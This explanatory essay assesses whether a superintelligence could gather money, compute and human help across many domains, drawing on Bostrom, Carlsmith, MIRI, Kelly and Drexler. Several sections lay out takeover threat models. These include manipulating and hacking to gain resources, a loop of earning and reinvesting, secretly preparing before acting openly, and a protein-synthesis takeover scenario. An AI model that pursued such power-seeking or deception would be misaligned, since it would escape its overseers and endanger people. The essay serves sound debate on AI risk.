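# Whether a superintelligence could gather resources and pursue goals humans cannot understand, across many domains at once

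## The claim, its source and its terms

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that far surpasses the most capable human minds. The idea goes back at least to the mid-1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that would outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) adopts his definition. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since Good about what such a machine could do, and some expect it to use its many abilities to acquire money, computing power, energy and human help, and to use these to pursue goals people might not share or even understand.

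*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) makes this claim. It describes a superintelligence as "multi-faceted, and therefore potentially capable of mobilizing a diversity of resources", which it would use for objectives that humans may be unable to understand, let alone control.

Their paper's main result is a theorem that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program and input, whether running the program will harm people. They concluded from this that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence. The sentence about resources comes earlier, where they explain why rules of conduct such as the novelist Isaac Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" would not be enough for a superintelligence. They give no argument or citation for it, and the theorem doesn't support it. The proof needs a machine that can run any program, takes in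 the state of the world and can perform at least one harmful operation. It doesn't depend on how many fields the machine is good at, what it owns or what it wants. The journal version published five years later, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), allowed for approximate safety checks with a small rate of error but kept the sentence about resources word for word.

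The claim depends mostly on its "therefore", the inference from having many abilities to being able to use many kinds of resources. A person can have many abilities but hardly any resources, like a polymath in prison, or the reverse, as the heir to a fortune might. The argument therefore needs to explain how the machine would get resources. Perhaps it earns money, persuades people to help, or has owners who give it control of resources from the start. Alfonseca and colleagues do not say which.

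### What counts as a superintelligence

*Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (2016) takes its idea of superintelligence from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has defined the word several times in slightly different ways. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom defined it as an intellect "much smarter" than the best human minds in nearly all fields, among them social skills, general wisdom and creative work in science. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he strengthened "much smarter" to "vastly outperforms". The 2016 paper quotes his 2014 book, which says that a superintelligence far outdoes human thinking "in virtually all domains of interest". A domain here is a field of activity with its own skills and knowledge, such as mathematics, trade or persuasion.

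Under any of these wordings, a superintelligence must be capable across many domains, so a machine that excels at only one thing doesn't qualify. Bostrom's example in 2003 was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion. It was smart in a single domain, and even there it was not vastly better than the best humans. A superintelligence is therefore "multi-faceted" by definition, but it is an open question whether the machines people build will ever fit that definition.

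Bostrom does not count existing corporations or the scientific community as superintelligences, although they command resources in many domains and do things no single person could. They are too loosely integrated to count as one intellect, and in many fields they do much worse than a single human. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". In his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a very large and very well coordinated body of knowledge workers that can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology. With enough collective intelligence, that organisation would qualify. It might still get a few big questions wrong and end in collapse, since the definition does not require wisdom.

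The book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best on tasks that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, just as humans can do things that other animals cannot. Bostrom thinks that in the long run each form could produce the others, and so carry out the same tasks.

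In the short run, the difference between the forms matters for the 2016 claim. A mind that was merely fast might think too quickly for anyone to follow, but a patient reader with a record of its thoughts could work through them afterwards. The collective form is the most obvious fit for acting in many domains at once. Goals that people could never understand seem to require something like the quality form. Bostrom writes of problems that can't be solved piece by piece and may require concepts "too deep or too complicated" for present-day humans to discover or use.

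Neil Lawrence (2016), in *Machine Learning Futures 6*, complained that Bostrom defines superintelligence as outperforming humans in every intelligent capability without ever defining intelligence. An earlier article by Bostrom, *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), does give a working definition, which is roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, uses a looser one, the "ability to accomplish goals". A system with money and machines can accomplish more goals than the same system without them, so on the looser definition resources are partly what makes it intelligent, and it follows almost by definition that a superintelligence could gather them. Bostrom's narrower definition separates thinking from the means of acting, so the step from superintelligence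 to gathering resources still needs an argument.

### Five parts of the claim

The sentence runs together several things that could be true or false separately.

1. Breadth: a single system would be strong in virtually every domain. The writer Kevin Kelly disputes this on the ground that intelligence has many dimensions, and the engineer Eric Drexler expects wide ability to come as a collection of separate services.
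2. Command of resources: the system's intellect would bring money, energy, machines and people's cooperation within its reach. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, reviewing Bostrom's 2014 book, objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a matching gain in power.
3. The drive to gather them: the system would actually seek resources, and go on seeking them. *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* denies, as its title announces, that the activity would last.
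4. Simultaneous action: the system would pursue one aim in many domains at the same time. Few writers reject this outright, but *Superintelligence 5* points to the obstacles, which are that some tasks do not divide and that the parts of a divided system must spend effort on communicating.
5. Incomprehensible objectives: humans would be unable to understand what the resources were for. Bostrom, on whom Alfonseca and colleagues lean for much else, is a partial dissenter here, and argued in 2012 that people might predict a good deal about a superintelligence's behaviour.

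The claim is true only if all five parts are true, so it can be no more probable than the least probable part. But the parts are not independent. A system that is good at trade, programming and persuasion, for example, has more ways to get resources than one that only plays chess. Multiplying the five probabilities as if the parts were independent would therefore make the claim look less probable than it is.

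The claim is about what a superintelligence *could* do, and the sentence uses "potentially" twice. One coherent example is enough to show that something could happen, but showing that it would happen requires knowing which systems people will build, how they will train them and what access they will give them. Writers on the subject easily shift from "could" to "would". John Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1*, underlined the "could be" in Bostrom's supposition that programmers could give a machine stable and overwhelming goals, because a later defence in Bostrom's book depends on that mere possibility. But the claim is too easy to satisfy if "could" means only that an idea contains no contradiction. The version worth testing is whether a superintelligence could do these things given known physics and the kinds of machine that engineers know how to make or can foresee making.

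### Language models, agents, rewards and benchmarks

Much of the evidence comes from language models, which are computer programs that take in text and produce text. A language model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Programmers train it on billions of examples. When its output is wrong, a training algorithm slightly changes the strengths of the connections, and the network gradually picks up patterns of language and a great deal of information about the world. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Because the network learns these patterns from examples and programmers do not write them, it is hard to say how a given model arrives at its answers, though this is only part of the reason.

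Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, usually comes afterwards. The model tries something, a scoring procedure scores the result, and the algorithm adjusts the network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The scores may reflect what human raters prefer or an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. The word "reward" can mislead, because it refers to a number that developers use to change the model, and it does not follow that the model wants that number. Alfonseca and colleagues moved rather quickly here. They described a program that had learned arcade games by reinforcement as "motivated by" maximising reward, and saw in it the possibility of machines that aim at their own survival.

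A language model that only answers questions affects the world through the people who read its answers, while an AI agent can also act directly. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses the term "agent" for an AI that can make plans, carry out tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and interact with its surroundings with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files, acting on the web or delegating work to other agents. Developers typically build an agent by connecting a model to tools such as a memory, a web browser and control of a computer. An agent's first means of commanding resources are therefore whatever its developers and users connect it to.

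Researchers measure ability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks used to compare systems. One well-known benchmark uses software tasks that take a human professional anything from seconds to hours, and records how reliably a model completes them. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes consistent gaps between benchmark scores and performance on messier work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the abilities of AI systems "jagged", meaning that one system can do very well on hard tests and fail at some basic tasks. This makes it difficult to judge the breadth of a system's abilities from a few high scores.

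### Goals and the orthogonality thesis

Philosophers distinguish an agent's final goals, which it wants for their own sake, from its instrumental goals, which it wants because they help with something else. Someone who saves money to buy a house wants the money for the house, and very likely wants the house for the sake of a final goal such as comfort or security. Resources are nearly always instrumental goals. The main argument that a superintelligence would seek resources is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental ones.

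A second thesis, which Bostrom set out in 2012 as the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. For example, a machine of any intelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or about making as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at every point, though he allows a few exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

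The usual objection to the thesis is that a highly intelligent system would not want something stupid. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) attributes a version of this objection to the psychologist Steven Pinker, and concedes that nearly all humans fit the pattern, with high intelligence and certain objectives rarely occurring together. Bostrom replies that humans are a poor sample of possible minds, because they have nearly identical brains and a shared evolutionary history, and an artificial mind need have neither. He also uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at working out how to get what one wants. The moral philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. One may well call that man irrational, but he could still be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends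 a narrower version of the thesis, beginning with the argument that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe.

If the thesis is right, it shows only that strange goals are possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that it concerns logical possibility and does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice. It includes no estimate of how often strange goals would arise in machines trained on human writing and for human customers. It also has less to do with incomprehensible goals than one might expect, because a bizarre goal, such as counting grains of sand, can be easy to understand.

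### Three senses of "incomprehensible"

People call a machine incomprehensible when they cannot predict its actions, cannot follow its reasoning, or cannot grasp its goal even after an explanation. In ordinary life, any one of these can happen without the others.

A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster knows that the grandmaster is trying to win, and can usually see the point of a move once somebody explains it. The beginner cannot predict the grandmaster's moves but can still be confident of losing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a camp that thinks about superintelligence in this way. Its members hold that nobody can predict the precise course of events after such a system escapes human control, but they still forecast the end of human civilisation.

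Reasoning is different, because a person may be unable to follow it even when they can predict the actions and know the goal. A patient with a rare disease may know that the specialist will prescribe the same tablets every month to keep them alive, but not understand the biochemistry behind the dose. The patient then has no way to check the steps that led to it.

A goal is incomprehensible in the full sense if humans cannot acquire the concepts needed to understand it. A dog can learn that its owner leaves the house at eight every morning, but it cannot understand what paying off a mortgage is, because it has no concept of debt or of a bank and cannot acquire one. If some goals are similarly beyond humans, people might watch a machine pursue one for years without learning what it was.

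The 2016 sentence refers to *objectives* that humans cannot comprehend, as a dog cannot comprehend a mortgage. Alfonseca and colleagues surround it with points about the other two senses, predicting a machine's actions and following its reasoning. On actions, they open with Alan Turing's remark that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not done enough calculation to know what to expect. On reasoning, they note just before the sentence that the representations a machine learns may be hard for humans to understand and scrutinise. Their worked example, borrowed from Bostrom, is a machine tasked with maximising happiness that destroys all life on earth and runs fast simulations of happy thoughts instead. Its plan is horrifying and few people would have predicted it, but humans wrote the objective themselves.

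## The case that a superintelligence would act this way

Alfonseca and colleagues gave no argument for their sentence about resources, but other writers have argued at length for something close to it. Bostrom did so in his 2014 book, and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave a more guarded version in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The bluntest version is *The Problem*, a 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who reviewed the essay, reached much the same conclusion in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published the same year.

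All of these writers have a larger worry than the 2016 claim. They think AI systems could take control of the world away from people, and that gathering resources would be a stage in doing so. Their reasoning has three main steps.

### Step 1: Human control of the planet came from thinking

Other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws than humans. Bostrom attributes human dominance to a slightly larger set of mental faculties, which let people pass on knowledge so well that each generation could build on the last. His book *Superintelligence* cites an estimate that people now take 24% of the planet's net plant growth for their own use. The survival of gorillas depends more on human decisions than on the gorillas themselves, and Bostrom expects human survival to depend in the same way on a machine that out-thinks people. In a 2009 essay, also called *Superintelligence*, he suggested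 that brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops.

Carlsmith points to Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine as things that no other species could have made. He argues that human thinking is "nowhere near any sort of hard limit". A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second. A computer chip can run at two billion cycles a second, and a supercomputer can be the size of a warehouse. These figures show that there is room to improve on the human brain, but not how much better a machine could think, because faster switching does not by itself improve thinking.

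MIRI cites the board game Go, in which programs went in about a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. One of them, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and passed every human player in three days, without seeing any human games. Human ability was evidently not a natural stopping point in Go. But Go has fixed rules and a program can play itself millions of times, which is not true of diplomacy or running a company.

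The weak point is the step from "intelligence made humans powerful" to "more intelligence would bring more power". Ernest Davis, whose review *Superintelligence 8* quotes, pointed out that brains grew much more before humans appeared than in the last small increase that led to humans, yet the earlier growth brought no comparable power. Bostrom compares the gap between a supercomputer and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. Carlsmith raises a similar doubt about his own side's argument, noting that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. He calls the argument from human dominance "suggestive, but far from airtight".

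Some readers in the discussion below *Superintelligence 8* attributed human capabilities to culture. One argued that people 20,000 years ago were closer in capabilities to chimpanzees than to anyone with modern technology, although human intelligence has changed far too little since then to explain the difference. Another replied that Stone Age humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did.

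The cultural explanation weakens the case less than it might seem. Bostrom says that intelligence worked largely by helping people accumulate knowledge, and a language model starts with an enormous amount of accumulated human knowledge from its training data. But if what mattered was crossing the threshold at which knowledge could build up across generations, then human history contains one such jump and gives no assurance of another at higher levels of intelligence. Step 1 makes it plausible that a much better thinker would be powerful, but it doesn't establish how much power each further gain in intelligence would bring.

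### Step 2: A few abilities can obtain the others

Bostrom lists six tasks that matter for getting one's way in the world, and calls outstanding ability at any of them a "superpower". According to *Superintelligence 8*, an ability counts only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. He does not try to measure a superintelligence on a single scale. If someone established that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, he writes, nobody would know what it could do, and it might only be good at IQ questions.

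| Superpower | Skills involved | What it would obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research on improving thought | Greater intelligence for the system itself |
| Strategising | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Distant goals, even against clever opponents |
| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | Human helpers, release from confinement, decisions by states and organisations |
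| Hacking | Finding and using security flaws | Computing power, stolen money, control of infrastructure and military robots |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technology, such as biotechnology | Military force, surveillance, automated settlement of space |
| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that people will pay for | Wealth, and through it influence, services and hardware |

Alfonseca and colleagues left out this link between many abilities and many resources. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university seminar's outline of his argument, states the premise more strongly, saying that even an early superintelligence would have the "cognitive and physical means" to control any resources on earth. Bostrom himself assumes less. He imagines a system that begins as software and later acquires physical means by hacking into machines, persuading people or paying them.

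A full superintelligence would have all six superpowers from the outset. A lesser system could use one superpower to gain others. Bostrom makes this point in reply to people who picture advanced AI as a brilliant nerd with no social sense. A system very good at AI research could develop whatever social skills it lacked. One very good at strategy but poor at research might get human programmers to choose to improve it.

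### A worked example: earning, buying and hiring

Bostrom mentions both lawful and unlawful ways for a system to earn money when it has internet access but no money, machines or staff of its own. The lawful ways are the more interesting test because they don't depend on anyone's computers being insecure.

1. The system does paid work such as programming or translation. This rests on economic productivity. Somebody also has to hold the bank account and sign the contracts, so the system needs its owner's permission or another person's help, and getting that rests on persuasion.
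2. It spends the income on renting computers, and runs more copies of itself to do more work. Choosing how much to reinvest, and in what, rests on strategy.
3. It hires people for what it can't do through a network, such as visiting a site, assembling equipment or running a laboratory test. This rests mainly on money, with enough social skill to find and manage employees.
4. It pays for research into better AI. Turning that research into new abilities rests on intelligence amplification, whether the system does the work or employs people who can.

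Steps 1 and 2 of the example form a loop, and its speed depends on the profit margin. If each copy earns 10% more in a month than it costs to run, and the system reinvests everything, then the number of copies after *t* months is 1.1 to the power *t*. It doubles about every seven months and reaches a thousand in about six years. With a margin of 50%, reaching a thousand takes about 17 months. These percentages are invented, and the real margin would depend on the competition as well as on the system's skill. If rival firms can run equally good systems, they will push the price of the work down towards the cost of the computing, and growth will slow or stop. Growth may also slow or stop because the owner keeps the profits.

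In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, an interview on the site of his publisher, Oxford University Press, Bostrom said that a superintelligence with no direct means of affecting the physical world might manipulate people into acting for it or giving it access to what it needs. The manipulation may not have to be subtle. Bostrom retells a takeover scenario of Yudkowsky's in which an AI designs proteins, orders the matching DNA by email from commercial laboratories, and pays someone to mix the contents of the vials, or tricks them into it. Designing the proteins takes superhuman skill, but people find willing strangers online every day, as Bostrom remarks.

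Carlsmith describes further obstacles. Computing power may be both common and in heavy demand, chip factories cost billions of dollars, and some research needs workers, equipment and slow physical experiments. Large projects are also hard to hide. A laboratory that notices its system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut the system down. Success can also provoke resistance. Two readers of *Superintelligence 8* discussed an AI that trades shares. One feared that it might gather trillions of dollars. The other thought governments would first close the stock markets and make buyers sign on paper in person.

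People may also give the system resources in return for its help, so it may not need to earn money itself. Carlsmith imagines chimpanzees who could design vaccines, cure cancer and win elections for those who consult them. Even people who knew the chimpanzees might one day seize power would find it hard to refuse their help during a pandemic, or when a rival was using it. As more people consulted them, the chimpanzees would gain more influence. This seems a more likely way to gain large resources than freelance work, since governments and big companies already have money, buildings and staff.

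### How many domains does step 2 need?

An AI does not need to be superior in every domain to gain significant power. Carlsmith asks only that a system outperform the best humans at "some set of tasks" that bring this power, for example research, engineering, strategy, hacking or persuasion, and he says this falls short of superintelligence. Bostrom thinks it is "not clear" whether a system could have some of what he calls superpowers for long without gaining the rest. He thinks a machine with even one superpower would probably be as hard to build as a machine with general human-level intelligence. He can imagine an exception, an engineering AI that designs superb molecular machines and has no other skills, but he suspects that in practice it would need much wider abilities to interpret what its users want, deal with unexpected faults and obtain materials.

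Turning ability into resources seems to require one or two outstanding abilities and ordinary competence in several others. Deep Blue could not have made money from its chess on its own, because it could not find a customer, negotiate a fee or understand an invoice, all of which its owner, IBM, could do. A narrow system with capable owners can therefore bring in a great deal, but the resources belong to the owners and serve their purposes.

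Some of the six superpowers are also better than others at producing the rest. A system with money can hire strategists and researchers, but they will be human, and no better than anyone else's. To get *superhuman* strategy, it has to fund AI research that succeeds. Hacking and persuasion can likewise obtain computers and allies, but they can't directly produce a better mind. Every route to all six superpowers therefore requires intelligence amplification, which Carlsmith warns may need a lot of computing power, data and trial and error. A feedback loop in which better AI produces better AI could also slow to a stop.

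This is a serious gap in the argument that one superpower leads to world domination, but it matters much less for the 2016 claim, which requires only that a system use many kinds of resources. Money can buy most of them, and people's cooperation can supply much of the rest, so a system could have a large and varied stock of resources without becoming superhuman at everything.

### Step 3: Training does not write in a chosen goal

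After two steps about what a system could do, the third is about what goals it would pursue. MIRI begins by arguing that any AI able to finish long and difficult projects will behave as if it had a goal. Plans fail in the real world, so the system has to find ways around obstacles and keep going. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which finds another plan if an opponent blocks its first and does not go easy out of fairness. A system can behave this way without having anything like human desires.

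Developers may not be able to choose the goal because, according to MIRI, they "grow" modern AI and do not design it. Training rewards a network only for what it does. Two systems with different goals can do the same thing in every training example. They then get the same score, so training does not favour the one the developers wanted.

Carlsmith gives the example of a system that developers train to find the exit of a maze, where a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. The system may learn to look for exits, or it may learn to look for green arrows. Nobody can tell which until it is tested in a maze where the arrow is somewhere else. Even though the developers rewarded exactly what they wanted, reaching the exit, they might end up with a system whose goal is to reach green arrows.

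Evolution is the most common real example. Natural selection favoured whatever helped people leave descendants, but produced people who want sex, status and sweet food, and who use contraception and eat junk food. Carlsmith also cites an experiment by David Ackley and Michael Littman in which simulated creatures evolved in a world where trees hid them from predators. The creatures grew so attached to trees that, once past the age of reproduction, they would starve rather than leave them.

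MIRI concludes that a superintelligence's goals would probably be odd and hopeless to guess. Nobody looking only at natural selection would have predicted that humans would prefer frozen ice cream to melted, or enjoy slapstick comedy. MIRI still expects such a system to want resources, on the same grounds as Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. Mathematicians have tried to prove versions of that thesis.

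In 2014 Bostrom gave more attention to a different danger, that a machine might carry out its goal in a way its makers never meant, like the happiness machine that destroys all life on earth. Old stories about careless wishes have the same moral. MIRI regards the comparison with wishes as too optimistic about present methods, because a genie at least pursues the goal the speaker put into words, and developers can't yet make a machine do even that.

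Carlsmith is less sure, and says that how often training produces the wrong goal is an open empirical question. Sophisticated systems that understand what their developers want might do best in training when they actually care about it. Developers can also search for situations that expose a bad goal, and may learn to read goals from a network's internal workings. Evolution involved no such checks. MIRI replies that a system may behave well because it can't yet seize power, so tests run before it can prove little. It compares training an AI to training a tiger not to eat its keeper, which teaches the tiger to connect certain acts with certain results but not to care about the keeper's life. The maze and tree examples show how a goal can go wrong, but they can't show how often this would happen in a large language model trained on a great deal of text about what people want.

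### Where the holders differ

In Bostrom's main scenario, an AI becomes better than its programmers at AI research and uses that skill to improve itself. Each improvement makes it better at improving itself, so its abilities grow rapidly. It then prepares in secret before acting openly. MIRI also expects superintelligence to follow quickly once machines have human-level breadth. The minimum it imagines is a small nation of brilliant scientists who work round the clock at ten thousand times human speed, which would give them nearly two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI admits that they would not produce two hundred years' worth of inventions a week, because experiments take time. But it expects such minds to avoid much of the delay by planning carefully and simulating first, as the designers of space probes do.

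Carlsmith thinks AI systems could end up with most of the power even if progress were gradual and no single developer were far ahead. But the speed of progress affects how much time people have to notice and correct problems. One reader of *The Problem* thought that three years of working with nearly human-level systems would make a takeover about three times less likely.

They also disagree about whether to expect one system or many. Bostrom's takeover scenario has a single AI with no equals. Carlsmith allows for many systems that compete and cooperate with one another, and observes that humans have power over chimpanzees even though no single human rules the world. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes both views among people who expect humanity to lose control, some of whom foresee a gradual handover of economic and political work to AI. It also describes a camp that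 accepts much of steps 1 and 2 but expects the builders to stay in charge. In that case a superintelligence might gather vast resources, but for purposes its owners chose.

Confidence varies widely. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not step in soon. In 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Carlsmith's includes the chance that nobody builds such systems by then. Both are also estimates of catastrophe, which goes well beyond gathering resources. Bostrom warns in his preface that many of the book's points are "probably wrong".

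Carlsmith is the most specific about where the case might fail. He doubts whether ideas such as "planning" and "objectives", which people developed to explain human behaviour, will fit advanced AI well enough to support predictions about it. A system might plan skilfully towards a bad goal but never consider plans that involve gaining power, perhaps because training had discouraged them. He finds that hard to picture in a system that understands how useful power would be, but he does not rule it out. He also insists that a system that seeks power may not get it, especially if the people trying to stop it have advanced AI of their own.

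## Two sceptical cases: ability stays divided, and intellect alone lacks means

Bostrom, Carlsmith and MIRI all expect machine intellect to become broad and to bring power. Some sceptics, including Kevin Kelly and Eric Drexler, doubt that a single machine would ever have the full range of abilities. Others, including the physician John Sotos and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argue that even a superb intellect can do little without means of action, which intellect alone does not provide.

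### No single scale of intelligence

Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, argued that intelligence can't be ranked on a single scale like loudness, though people often imagine it that way, with a mouse low on the scale, a genius high and a machine potentially higher still. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, because they are good at different kinds of thinking. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any human, though it is dim in most other ways. Kelly expects AI to develop the same way, into hundreds of new kinds of mind that exceed people in some respects, with no one machine better at everything.

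The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) have since made the argument more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They treat general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment. To score that ability with one number, someone has to list the goals and environments and decide how much weight each gets. For any choice of weights, another looks about as reasonable and gives a very different result. Some invented scores show the problem.

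| System | Mathematics | Persuasion | Average, equal weights | Average, persuasion counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 60 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 55 | 57 |
| C | 95 | 70 | 83 | 78 |

Whether A is more intelligent than B depends on the weights given to mathematics and persuasion, and no fact settles which weights are right. But C beats both on any weights, because it is better than either of them at both skills. Bostrom's definition requires this kind of superiority, which can be checked without a single scale of intelligence.

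*Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, addresses the objection. It answers "No" and accepts that gains in intelligence may not always bring gains in power. But it replies that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and humans are still far ahead of chimpanzees.

Kelly's better argument is about trade-offs. Engineers can't make a device that is best at everything, and a general-purpose tool tends to do many jobs passably and none very well. He points out that machines have long outrun and outlifted any person, yet after 200 years of industry no single machine beats an average human at every physical task.

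This shows that a general machine would probably lose to specialised ones, but not that it would lose to people. A penknife cuts worse than a kitchen knife and drives screws worse than a screwdriver, but it does both better than bare hands. Trade-offs are also most severe when resources are fixed, and a data centre has far more power and space to divide among its abilities than a human brain does. There was never much reason to build an industrial machine that did everything, because a factory owner could buy several.

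Kelly says he could be wrong and that someone might yet discover a universal measure of intelligence. He considers a superhuman AI takeover highly unlikely but not impossible.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI abilities to stay uneven, sometimes even within a single domain, and call this "strange intelligence". They argue that neither a silly mistake nor a brilliant IQ score proves whether such a system has great general ability. Finding out whether these abilities improve together requires measuring them.

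If AI ability stays uneven, there may never be a machine that fully meets Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. But a system can gather resources without excelling at everything. A gap in poetry or juggling would hardly matter, while a gap in a skill needed to get or keep resources would be serious. For instance, a superb negotiator that couldn't tell a real invoice from a fake one would soon lose whatever it earned.

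### Whether present methods lead there

Perhaps a broadly superior machine is possible but nobody knows how to build one. The computer scientist Newport (2026) makes this objection to Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He thinks superintelligence is many technical innovations away, if it can exist at all, and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. The companies hope their models will work out the missing steps themselves. Newport regards this as a futurist idea, dating from the 1960s, that lets people avoid the technical details.

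The age of the idea is little evidence of whether it is true, and Newport asserts the point about larger models without arguing for it. Mathematical results since he wrote, on 10 September 2026, also weaken his case. OpenAI released more than seven hundred mathematical papers on 6 October, and a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, followed on 20 November. Lin (2026), in *Intelligence as Infrastructure*, concludes that machines now do mathematics better than any person who has ever lived. Mathematics is only one domain, and Lin adds that many scientists in other fields, particularly experimentalists, feel very differently about how close superintelligence is. Still, these results make it harder to be confident that present methods are stuck well below the best humans.

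A more cautious doubt is that progress could be very fast but uneven across domains. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI systems are starting to build themselves, but argues that automating AI research would not be enough for superintelligence in every domain. If that is right, Bostrom's "intelligence amplification" would not reliably produce the other superpowers. One reason to expect unevenness is that some abilities are easier to test than others. A computer can check a proof in minutes, so a system can practise on millions of them, whereas it may take years to find out whether a diplomatic strategy was good, and people will still disagree about the result.

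Newport also complains that journalists treat AI and language models as the same thing. He says the systems that beat humans at games, predict the shapes of proteins and drive cars through cities have very little to do with language models. On this view, many of AI's most impressive abilities already belong to separate systems, built by different people in different ways.

### Many services and no single agent

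Unlike Kelly, Drexler (2019) accepts in *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI could come to surpass people at practically every task. He doubts that these abilities would belong to one mind with goals of its own, and expects them to stay divided among separate systems even as the machines become superhuman.

He calls his alternative "comprehensive AI services". A service does a task, such as translating a document or designing a component. Developing new services is also a task, and AI can take over more and more of it. Better AI could then speed up the research that produces better AI, though no system would be rewriting itself. Together, the services would have the abilities of a superintelligence, and agents would be one kind of product among many.

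Drexler's argument relies on a distinction between learning and competence. When a child learns French, the same person learns the language and later speaks it. Drexler thinks standard definitions of superintelligence are based on this human pattern, because they describe what a competent adult can do and then assume that the machine learns as it works. AI developers can separate the two. A company could use enormous computing power to train a translation program, then stop the training and sell copies that translate superbly but never learn anything new. The training process, which can create new abilities, would not itself act in the outside world.

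Drexler's scenario is a serious reply to the argument that one superpower leads to the rest. Bostrom imagines a system that is good at AI research and uses that skill to improve itself. In Drexler's scenario, a development process is good at AI research and its products go to customers, so a new ability doesn't automatically add to the power of whatever produced it.

He also denies that the services would add up to an agent. Theorists often represent an agent's goals with a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, and assume the agent tries to maximise that number. A single service might fit this description trivially, if its only aim is to translate a given page accurately. It could apply any amount of intelligence to that aim without having any other. But a system of such services need not maximise any overall utility function, just as a shopping street can supply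 nearly everything a town needs without having an aim of its own, although every shopkeeper on it has aims. If AI developed this way, there could be superhuman ability in every domain without any machine that gathers resources for its own purposes.

Drexler went further and predicted that general agents would offer "no compelling value", since separate services could do whatever customers wanted. This prediction has held up poorly. Newport, who is no enthusiast, says that millions of software developers use agents built on language models every day. Drexler also thought that developers would best achieve broad ability by combining well-focused components, but language models got much of their breadth from one large stage of training on text about many subjects. People evidently do want to buy agents, though neither development shows that a collection of services must turn into one.

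### One buyer for all the services

Separate services can still serve a single purpose if one customer buys them all. Suppose a wealthy person wants to corner the world market in some metal. They could buy price forecasts, contracts, negotiation, freight planning and accounting from five different services. A buyer managing all this alone would soon run out of attention, because someone has to decide what to order next and notice when the work is bad. But Drexler expects superhuman planning to be one of the available services, so the buyer could pay for that too.

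This arrangement would have the breadth that Alfonseca and colleagues describe and could combine many kinds of resources. But the objective would be the buyer's, and other people could presumably understand it.

The buyer could also be an AI agent. It would need money or an account that the sellers accept, some skill at breaking a large goal into separate orders, and enough judgement to tell good work from bad. It would not need to be outstanding at law or logistics, any more than a chief executive does. Drexler's list of risks partly concedes this. He says that AI services could help people develop dangerous agents and could empower "bad actors". He also says that the conditions for preventing agent-like behaviour from emerging among services need further study, and he expects self-modifying agents to become easier to build over time, though less useful.

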